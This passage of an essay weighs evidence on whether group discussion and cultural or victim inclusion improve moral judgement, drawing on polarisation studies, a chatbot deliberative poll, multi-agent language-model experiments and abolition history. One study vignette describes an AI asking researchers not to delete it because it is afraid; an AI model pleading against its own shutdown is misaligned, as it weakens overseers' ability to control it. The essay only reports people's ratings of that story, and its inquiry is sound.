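Discussion can make a group more extreme, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. In 1970 David Myers and George Bishop had high-school students discuss racial issues with others who held similar attitudes, and the gap between the more and less prejudiced groups widened. Later researchers found similar effects in attitudes to punishment, religion and the equality of the sexes. But Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein reported in 1978 that when a group contained two opposing camps, discussion brought them closer together.

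Navajas and colleagues found that a group's average rating moved away from the middle of the scale in 41.1% of debates, moved towards it in 42.5% and stayed the same in the rest. Moves towards the middle averaged 1.49 points, compared with 1.11 for moves away from it. These figures imply that the average debate moved a group only about 0.18 points towards the middle. People in a control experiment without discussion moved towards the middle by a similar amount. Those who started below the midpoint rose by 0.27 points and those who started above it fell by 0.15. Discussion may therefore have had no moderating effect overall, although it had large effects on particular groups.

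The distribution of a group's starting ratings helps to explain which way the group moved. Groups with evenly spaced ratings were more likely to become moderate, and groups with lopsided ratings that reached agreement were less likely to. Suppose three people start at 0, 9 and 10. Their average is 6.3, but the middle rating is 9, so the group becomes more extreme if it settles on that rating.

There is some evidence that mixed groups are less prone to extremism, but moderation, agreement and accuracy are different things. The table gives the average distance between members' ratings and the right rating for three invented groups of three.

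| Ratings before and after | Do they agree? | Is the average more moderate? | Average error if the action is wholly unacceptable (0) | Average error if it is wholly acceptable (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 9, 10 → 9, 9, 9 | yes | no | rises from 6.3 to 9 | falls from 3.7 to 1 |
| 4, 10, 10 → 7, 7, 7 | yes | yes | falls from 8 to 7 | rises from 2 to 3 |
| 6, 8, 10 → 5, 7, 9 | no | yes | falls from 8 to 7 | rises from 2 to 3 |

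An observer can tell from the ratings alone whether a group has agreed or become more moderate, but the last two columns require knowing the right answer. Polarisation can improve accuracy, for example if a group that mildly disapproves of an abhorrent value comes to condemn it outright. The danger for a tribunal is that discussion would amplify its members' initial leaning, so the ruling would depend more on who was chosen.

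In one story, about a kind of mind that a tribunal might well have to consider, researchers delete an artificial intelligence every night, and one day it tells them that it is afraid and asks them not to. People in Buenos Aires found the deletion fairly acceptable on average, rating it 6.6 before discussion and 6.8 afterwards. If such a program could suffer, the discussions moved people slightly further from the truth, whether or not their groups agreed.

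The philosopher Marcus Arvan would object to this way of describing the problem. He argues in *The Dark Side of Morality* that people polarise partly because they think moral truths are discovered. He proposes that people create moral truths by negotiating compromises, and expects this view to reduce polarisation. If he is right, agreement is much closer to accuracy than the table implies. But the program in the story took no part in the negotiation, and chickens and people not yet born wouldn't either.

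### Groups and the greater good

Discussion can also change what a group is willing to accept. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) report that groups gave more utilitarian answers than their members did alone. Keshmirian's dissertation describes the paper's two experiments in detail.

In the first experiment, 73 people in Munich privately rated 16 stories in which someone broke a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. For example, a journalist hides evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would destroy a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. Each of 16 groups then discussed half of the stories, for up to three minutes per story, and agreed on a rating from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). Afterward, everyone privately rated all the stories again.

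The groups found the rule-breaking more acceptable than their members had in private. In the second round of private ratings, members' ratings returned roughly to where they had started. They had apparently agreed to verdicts they did not personally hold. A unanimous ruling from a tribunal could hide private disagreement in the same way, and a secret ballot after the discussion would help reveal it.

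The second experiment took place online, with 70 people in 15 groups, and used eight of the stories. The average rating was 3.87 in private, 4.11 in the groups and 4.01 in private afterwards. Only the rise from 3.87 to 4.11, a small effect on a seven-point scale, was statistically significant, so the experiment does not clearly confirm that people return to their original views.

Keshmirian and her colleagues think groups are more utilitarian because being with others makes it less stressful to approve of breaking a rule. In the second experiment, people reported less stress after the group stage than after the first private one. But they reported even less after the final private stage, when their ratings were no more utilitarian than the groups'. Keshmirian suggests that the calming effect of the group carried over. People may simply have relaxed as the task became familiar, and the experiment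 had no comparison group that repeated the questions without discussion.

A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used a mathematical model to separate concern for consequences, concern for moral rules and reluctance to act. Groups cared more about consequences than individuals did, but they cared just as much about rules and were equally reluctant to act. Psychologists dispute how well such models separate these motives. If the finding is right, groups become more utilitarian because they care more about consequences, whereas the stress explanation would lead one to expect them to care less about rules.

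Whether the shift is an improvement depends on which moral theory is correct. A utilitarian would say the groups judged better than their members, but someone who thinks a journalist must never conceal a murder would say they judged worse. A tribunal with the same tendency might too readily exclude a harmless minority value whenever the majority stood to gain.

Neither experiment tests the case for a mixed tribunal, because all the participants were native Germans and the researchers did not vary the makeup of the groups. Navajas and colleagues grouped people by where they sat, rather than by culture or politics. A direct test would randomly assign people from several traditions to mixed or uniform groups, ask every group the same moral questions, and score the answers on something like consistency.

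### A deliberative poll in four countries

Deliberative polls bring together much more varied people. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one on how AI chatbots should behave. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals in small online groups and questioned panels of experts (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Some proposals concerned whether chatbots may discuss offensive subjects and whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships.

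Participants from each country deliberated separately, in their own language, and Chang and colleagues say the event should count as four independent deliberations. The table shows the percentage of participants who thought AI had a positive impact.

| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 |
| Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 |
| Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 |
| United States | 49.8 | 54.4 |

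Opinion became more favourable in every country, but the countries did not converge. The gap between Brazil and the United States barely narrowed, from 27.8 points to 27.3, and the gap between Spain and Germany grew from 9.4 points to 13.6. On other questions, opinion shifted by different amounts in different countries. Agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, but by only 2.9 in Brazil and 3.9 in Germany.

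Within each country, people who used chatbots deliberated alongside people who did not, and the two groups generally moved towards each other on the proposals. This fits the idea that talking together narrows differences in a way that parallel discussions do not. It is weak evidence, because users and non-users mostly agreed to begin with and the comparison involves different questions.

The figures in the table are also weak evidence about moral judgement, since whether AI has a positive impact is largely a question of fact. They don't show that anyone became more accurate either. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials, but Meta, which sells AI products, helped to run the event and chose the countries. Only about one in ten of the people the pollsters first interviewed ended up taking part. Weighting the sample by age, sex and education cannot fully correct for other ways in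 which people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots differ from everyone else.

A newer forum, held in November 2025, had 503 participants from the United States and India. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they were wary of letting AI agents handle medical or financial tasks but became open to it if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval. They also preferred agents that ask users about their cultural norms to agents that make assumptions. The announcement gives no figures for these findings and doesn't make clear whether Americans and Indians ever met in the same group.

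### Language models with assigned values

Researchers can choose the mix of values exactly in groups of artificial agents, which is very hard to do with people. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, created communities of 4, 10 or 30 agents, all running on the same language model. They gave the agents values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes power, tradition and benevolence. They had the model write stories about ethical dilemmas and then draw its values from the stories, rather than simply naming a value for it.

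Some communities had agents with similar values, some had a balanced mix and some had agents with no assigned values. Huang and colleagues also varied whether each agent had one value or two compatible ones. The agents chatted in pairs for 25 rounds. Each then proposed two rules for a constitution and commented on the others' proposals, but they did not vote on the rules.

Huang and colleagues report that balanced communities scored highest on an index that included the depth of conversation and the quality of the rules. Uniform communities came next, and communities without assigned values came last. Agents with two values proposed 20–30% more high-quality rules than agents with one. Larger communities also did better, but the gains shrank as communities grew.

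The rules themselves differed less than these rankings suggest. Huang and colleagues sorted them by political philosophy. Among agents without assigned values, nearly 90% of the rules were "Rousseauian", roughly meaning that they stressed consensus and social harmony. With assigned values, 80.3% of the rules were Rousseauian and another 15.7% were "Lockean", stressing individual rights and fair procedure. This does not isolate the effect of diversity, because the comparison is between agents with and without assigned values.

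Some of the paper's broader claims lack support. Huang and colleagues state in the abstract that extreme diversity makes communities unstable, but the fully balanced communities scored highest in their results. They also describe a plateau beyond about 30 agents, although 30 was the largest number they tested. And a community could score well on their index by having varied, serious conversations, even if it agreed on a terrible constitution.

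Even a better simulation would be weak evidence about people. An agent told to value tradition has no family or congregation to answer to, and loses nothing if the others outvote it. It also may not hold that value stably. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) set out to test whether agents hold their assigned values stably, using agents based on real answers to the World Values Survey.

Artificial groups can also resemble human ones for different reasons. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested six language models and found that groups of them became more utilitarian, as human groups do, but through a different mechanism. Someone who saw only the verdicts could easily have concluded that the models were reproducing human deliberation. Huang's communities also risk correlated error, because if the underlying model has learned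 something false about cruelty, all 30 agents may share the mistake, whatever values their instructions assign them.

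## Historical cases of outsiders correcting local moral error

Experimenters have no agreed set of correct answers to moral questions, but there are a few historical practices that nearly everyone now condemns, and some record of who defended them and who objected. These records support another argument for inclusion. People who share an upbringing, or who all profit from a practice, may miss a wrong that a foreigner or a victim would notice at once. This argument assumes only that someone outside the group knows something its members don't and that the members are willing to listen, so it does not depend on Hong and Page's relay of improvements or on a theorem about votes.

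### Infanticide in Athens

In most of ancient Greece, parents could abandon an unwanted newborn to hunger or wild animals. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith tried to explain why even the civilised Athenians accepted this. He thought the practice began when parents were often too poor to keep both themselves and a child alive, and that the Greeks continued it out of habit long after this was no longer true. According to Smith, Aristotle thought magistrates should often encourage the practice, and Plato never criticised it. Even a tribunal of the ablest Athenian philosophers would therefore probably have approved it.

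The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen returned to this example in his article "Open and Closed Impartiality" (2002) and again in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), which adds that the Athenians were unfamiliar with societies that functioned well without infanticide. If so, their mistake was partly factual, since they thought the practice necessary, and a visitor from a society without infanticide could have corrected them by describing life there.

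The visitor would have had to be someone who objected to infanticide. Smith believed that the practice was common to all "savage nations", so many foreigners would have seen nothing wrong with it. An Egyptian might have helped, because the Greek geographer Strabo, writing about three centuries after Aristotle, reported that Egyptians reared every child born to them. But Strabo also reported that they cut the genitals of girls, so an Egyptian adviser might have corrected one Athenian error and recommended a new one. Greeks had also traded with Egypt for centuries by Aristotle's time, so contact alone was evidently not enough to change the Athenians' minds.

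### Hearing distant views

Sen uses the example against John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their wealth, talents or position. Sen calls this closed impartiality, because only members of the society take part. The veil stops rich members from favouring the rich, but it doesn't remove a prejudice that all the members share. Athenians who did not know whether they were rich or poor might still have approved of abandoning infants, because they might never have considered that they could be one of the infants.

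Open impartiality also takes in the judgements of disinterested people elsewhere. Sen's extreme example of closed impartiality is the Taliban's insistence, before the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan, that only Islamic clerics committed to sharia should try Osama bin Laden. Such a court could in principle have shown him no favour, but none of its members would have questioned the code they were applying. *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) argues that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for views from elsewhere. If so, Sen has been unfair to Rawls, but the reason for consulting foreigners still holds.

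Sen gives three reasons to consult people in other countries: we may identify with them, our decisions may affect them, and they may help us overcome our parochialism. Only the last concerns accuracy. He distinguishes "membership entitlement", a person's claim to be heard as a party to the decision, from "enlightenment relevance", the chance that hearing them will improve everyone's understanding. A foreigner with no stake in the decision can have enlightenment relevance without membership entitlement.

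This is an argument for hearing distant people, not for giving them seats. Sen writes that they come in "not as arbitrators". The group must properly consider the question their disagreement raises, but may then dismiss it. A tribunal of nine Danes could meet this standard by inviting objections from abroad and answering them in its rulings. It might even hear more traditions that way, since it can call a hundred witnesses but has only nine seats.

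Sen also doesn't expect outsiders and locals to agree about everything. They might agree to end slavery or famine while still disagreeing about income tax, and that would be enough agreement for a tribunal. The weakness of his proposal is that judges can listen to a witness and then rule as they always intended to, especially if they profit from the practice they are judging.

### Power and the abolition of slavery

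The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose ideal of relational equality Hicks adopted, has studied how people who profited from slavery reasoned about it. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), she observes that a nearly worldwide consensus formed during the nineteenth century that people have a right not to be enslaved. She asks how we can call this moral learning without assuming that our present view is correct.

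In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Agnes Tam sets out Anderson's account before criticising it. On this account, people with unaccountable power over others find it very hard to tell what is right from what they want. They bend the facts or the principles in ways that make their duties less demanding, often without realising it. One of Anderson's examples is Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem. He held that slavery violated universal human rights, but wanted to end it so gradually that many people would have remained slaves for decades. He imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly.

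In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson points out that Condorcet wanted equal rights for women immediately. She takes the difference from his position on slaves as a sign of bias. He could have answered that he did not expect women to take revenge. But he was isolated from the slaves whose behavior he was imagining, and people in that position can easily imagine whatever suits them.

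Abolitionists and enslaved people challenged this kind of reasoning. British campaigners founded their main society in 1787, and around 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, according to Blackwell's synopsis of a history of the campaign. Parliament responded slowly, according to a chronology by the Sentience Institute. The Commons voted for gradual abolition in 1792, but the Lords postponed it, and Parliament ended the trade only in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. Anderson told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that one or two people disliking slavery proves little, but that hundreds of thousands organising against it is very strong evidence that people cannot accept it as a shared rule.

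Testimony changed what some campaigners asked for. In Tam's summary of Anderson, white abolitionists tended to think that slavery was wrong because it was cruel and left people destitute, and that slaves deserved sympathy and protection. Black abolitionists corrected them by demanding full legal and political rights. Some audiences complained that former slaves gave only one side of the story. *It is time for the slaves to speak* quotes Moses Roper, who had escaped slavery in the United States and lectured in Britain, as replying that they had already heard the slaveholders' story 250 years earlier.

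By resisting, slaves provided evidence that argument could not. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier and better treated than wage workers in the North. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson replies that slaves continually escaped to the North, while free workers did not travel south and ask to be enslaved. This refutes the claim about happiness without appealing to a moral principle that slaveholders might reject. A tribunal could also use this kind of evidence without adding members, by asking who tries to leave a community and who tries to join it.

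Power continued to affect judgement after emancipation. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats the new labour systems of Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as "experiments in living", in which people test a moral principle by trying to live under it. White observers saw freed people refusing to work long hours and concluded that they were unfit for freedom. As Tam recounts, the freed people were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. So it matters who interprets an experiment as well as who designs it. A tribunal reviewing its old rulings would need to hear from the people who lived under them.

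Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, argues that we should judge whether a change in norms was progress by how people changed their minds. In her view, if a society changed its norms through bias reduction or experiments in living, we have reason to think the change was progress. She compares bias reduction to blinding in a medical trial, which makes a result more reliable but does not guarantee that it is true.

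Slaveholders also resisted abolition en masse, and in the United States they went to war over it. If mass refusal counts against a rule, theirs should count against abolition. Anderson can reply that power had biased the slaveholders. This reply does not assume that slavery is wrong, because people can see who holds power over whom before deciding that question. But powerless people can also be wrong. A persecuted sect, for example, might sincerely want its persecutors to suffer forever. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a summary of one of Anderson's lectures, notes that social movements can be reactionary as well as progressive.

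### What changed in Britain

Tam accepts that British abolition was moral progress but denies that it fits Anderson's account. Most of the founders, petitioners and boycotters were white Britons, and the enslaved people of the colonies did not take part as equals. She also argues that the British public knew slavery was wrong long before 1787. In Parliament, defenders of the trade avoided questions of justice and talked about the economy. She credits the abolitionists with making the trade a matter of national honour, so that people who already disapproved of it felt obliged, as Britons, to act.

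If Tam is right, the campaign changed what people did more than what they believed. But she also writes that the public regarded the trade as a necessary evil, and a tribunal member who thinks a practice is evil but necessary will vote to admit it. So the campaign changed the verdict that matters here, though perhaps without teaching anyone that slavery was cruel.

Her history also gives a reason to include victims. Ottobah Cugoano, a former slave, published a book in 1787 calling for the abolition of slavery itself, while the abolitionist movement aimed only at the slave trade. Parliament took another 46 years to reach his position, which nearly everyone now thinks was correct. Cugoano's experience may well have improved his own judgement, but he didn't soon persuade the rest of the movement.

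Historians dispute the other causes. According to the Revolution 250 Podcast, Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital* treats abolition partly as a way for Britons to restore their moral standing after the American Revolution. Religion also mattered, on both sides. *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes how some Protestants opposed slavery ever more forcefully while others defended it in ever more idealistic terms. Giving Protestants a seat on a tribunal in 1800 could therefore have added either an opponent or a defender of slavery.

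### Cases chosen by their outcome

Infanticide and slavery are famous examples because the critics won and we agree with them. Outside critics have also condemned harmless practices. Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremony at which Indigenous families on the Pacific coast give away property, from 1885 to 1951 because missionaries and officials thought it wasteful and immoral. This was open impartiality of a sort, and it led to a wrongful exclusion.

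Suppose outsiders examine 100 local practices, 10 of them abhorrent. They condemn 8 of the 10, but also 27 of the 90 tolerable ones, so only 8 of their 35 condemnations (23%) are right. A historian who collected cases of outsiders exposing a real wrong would find the 8 correct condemnations and none of the 27 mistaken ones. Nobody has compiled a full list of what outsiders have condemned, so we do not know what proportion of their actual condemnations were right.

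We also judge the earlier view by the standards of the later one. Anderson tries to avoid this by judging the process by which views changed, but Tam reports that she treats abolition and similar cases as proof that the process is reliable. If we trust the process because it led to abolition, we can't then use it to show that abolition was progress. Anderson needs an independent reason to think that power distorts judgement, and she has one. Slaveholders claimed that slaves were content, and contemporaries could see that this was false.

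### A wrong that most cultures accepted

Slavery is also the strongest historical evidence against relying on cultural diversity. In *Slavery and Social Death*, the sociologist Orlando Patterson (1982) writes that slavery has existed since before recorded history, in both the simplest and the most civilised societies. Every region of the world has had it at some time. Patterson writes that it was firmly established in all the great early centres of civilisation and became more important in the periods that modern Westerners most admire.

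Patterson took 66 slaveholding societies from a standard sample of 186 cultures for his statistical analysis, according to The New York Review of Books. He chose those with enough data, so the figures don't mean that only about a third of societies had slaves. His reading covered Chinese, Japanese, Korean, and medieval Welsh and Irish texts. A tribunal of a Roman senator, a Korean official, a Welsh prince and six rulers from other slaveholding societies would have been very culturally diverse. It would probably still have approved of slavery unanimously, though its members might have disagreed about who could be enslaved.

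Somebody on such a panel might have had doubts about slavery. In its introduction to an interview with Brown, 80,000 Hours says that people in many civilisations questioned slavery and that slaves periodically attacked it, but that nobody mounted an enduring moral campaign against it before the British movement of the 1700s. Brown infers that abolition was not inevitable, since otherwise we would expect several independent movements. If he is right, adding another culture to the panel would have been very unlikely to add an abolitionist.

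These rulers shared an error even though many of their societies had little or no contact, so they can't all have copied it. A likelier cause is that rulers everywhere gained from other people's unpaid labour. Mixing cultures does not reduce a correlated error of that kind, because group members from different traditions still share the interest that misleads them. If Smith is right, infanticide in Athens was more a matter of habit, so a foreigner with different habits could have helped correct it.

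Including the people a practice harms is therefore different from including many cultures, and the two can require opposite choices. Suppose a tribunal draws nine members by lot from a single society where a third of the people are slaves, roughly the proportion in the slave states of the American South in 1860. The panel has a 97% chance of including at least one slave. But if all the slaves vote to exclude slavery and everyone else votes to admit it, a majority excludes it only 14% of the time. The slaves would usually have to persuade at least one free member, and the free members would have to let them speak without fear of punishment.

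One seat might not represent them well either. Hanley (2015) studied six Black authors who published in Britain between 1770 and 1830 and found that they disagreed on how, or even whether, to abolish the slave trade and slavery.

Under this principle, people on both sides of a ruling can also claim to be affected. If a tribunal admits eternal punishment as a value, it harms the people who would be punished, while excluding it means that those who hold the value lose their share. Giving seats to everyone with something to lose would bring back the problem of pernicious diversity, which is another reason to hear both groups as witnesses instead.

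### People and animals who cannot take part

Athenian infants could not testify, petition or escape, so Anderson's remedy would not have helped them. Only other people could have objected on their behalf. Animals are in a similar position, but some of their behaviour resembles the evidence she draws from escapes. For example, researchers can measure how heavy a door a hen will push open to reach a nest. Humans have also sometimes acted without pressure from the victims. The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep in 1822, eleven years before it voted to end slavery in most of its colonies.

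Cultural diversity may be more useful for judging the treatment of animals than it was for judging slavery, if the founders choose the cultures with that question in mind. Jains, who try to avoid killing any animal, could tell a tribunal from experience how a community lives without meat. Sen thought the Athenians lacked this kind of knowledge. Nine members from nine meat-eating countries would provide much less of it.

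Future people pose a different problem, because a decision can affect which of them will exist. Sen imagines two sets of institutions, one leading to a population of 5 million and the other to the same 5 million plus another million. If all 6 million could take part and chose the institutions that lead to the smaller population, a million of the participants would never exist. If only the 5 million took part and chose the larger population, a million people would have had no say in institutions that shape their lives. A tribunal that divided galaxies between people who wanted to fill them and people who wanted to leave them empty would face the same difficulty. Sen thinks the impartial spectator avoids this incoherence, because a spectator need not belong to the affected group, but he grants that deciding how large a population should be would still be very hard.

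A tribunal could appoint advocates for animals and future people, but the advocates might misunderstand what their clients need. White abolitionists made that kind of mistake when they asked for pity, and Black abolitionists were there to correct them. Animals and future people cannot correct their advocates. Appointing two rival advocates for each group would at least give each advocate a reason to look for the other's mistakes.
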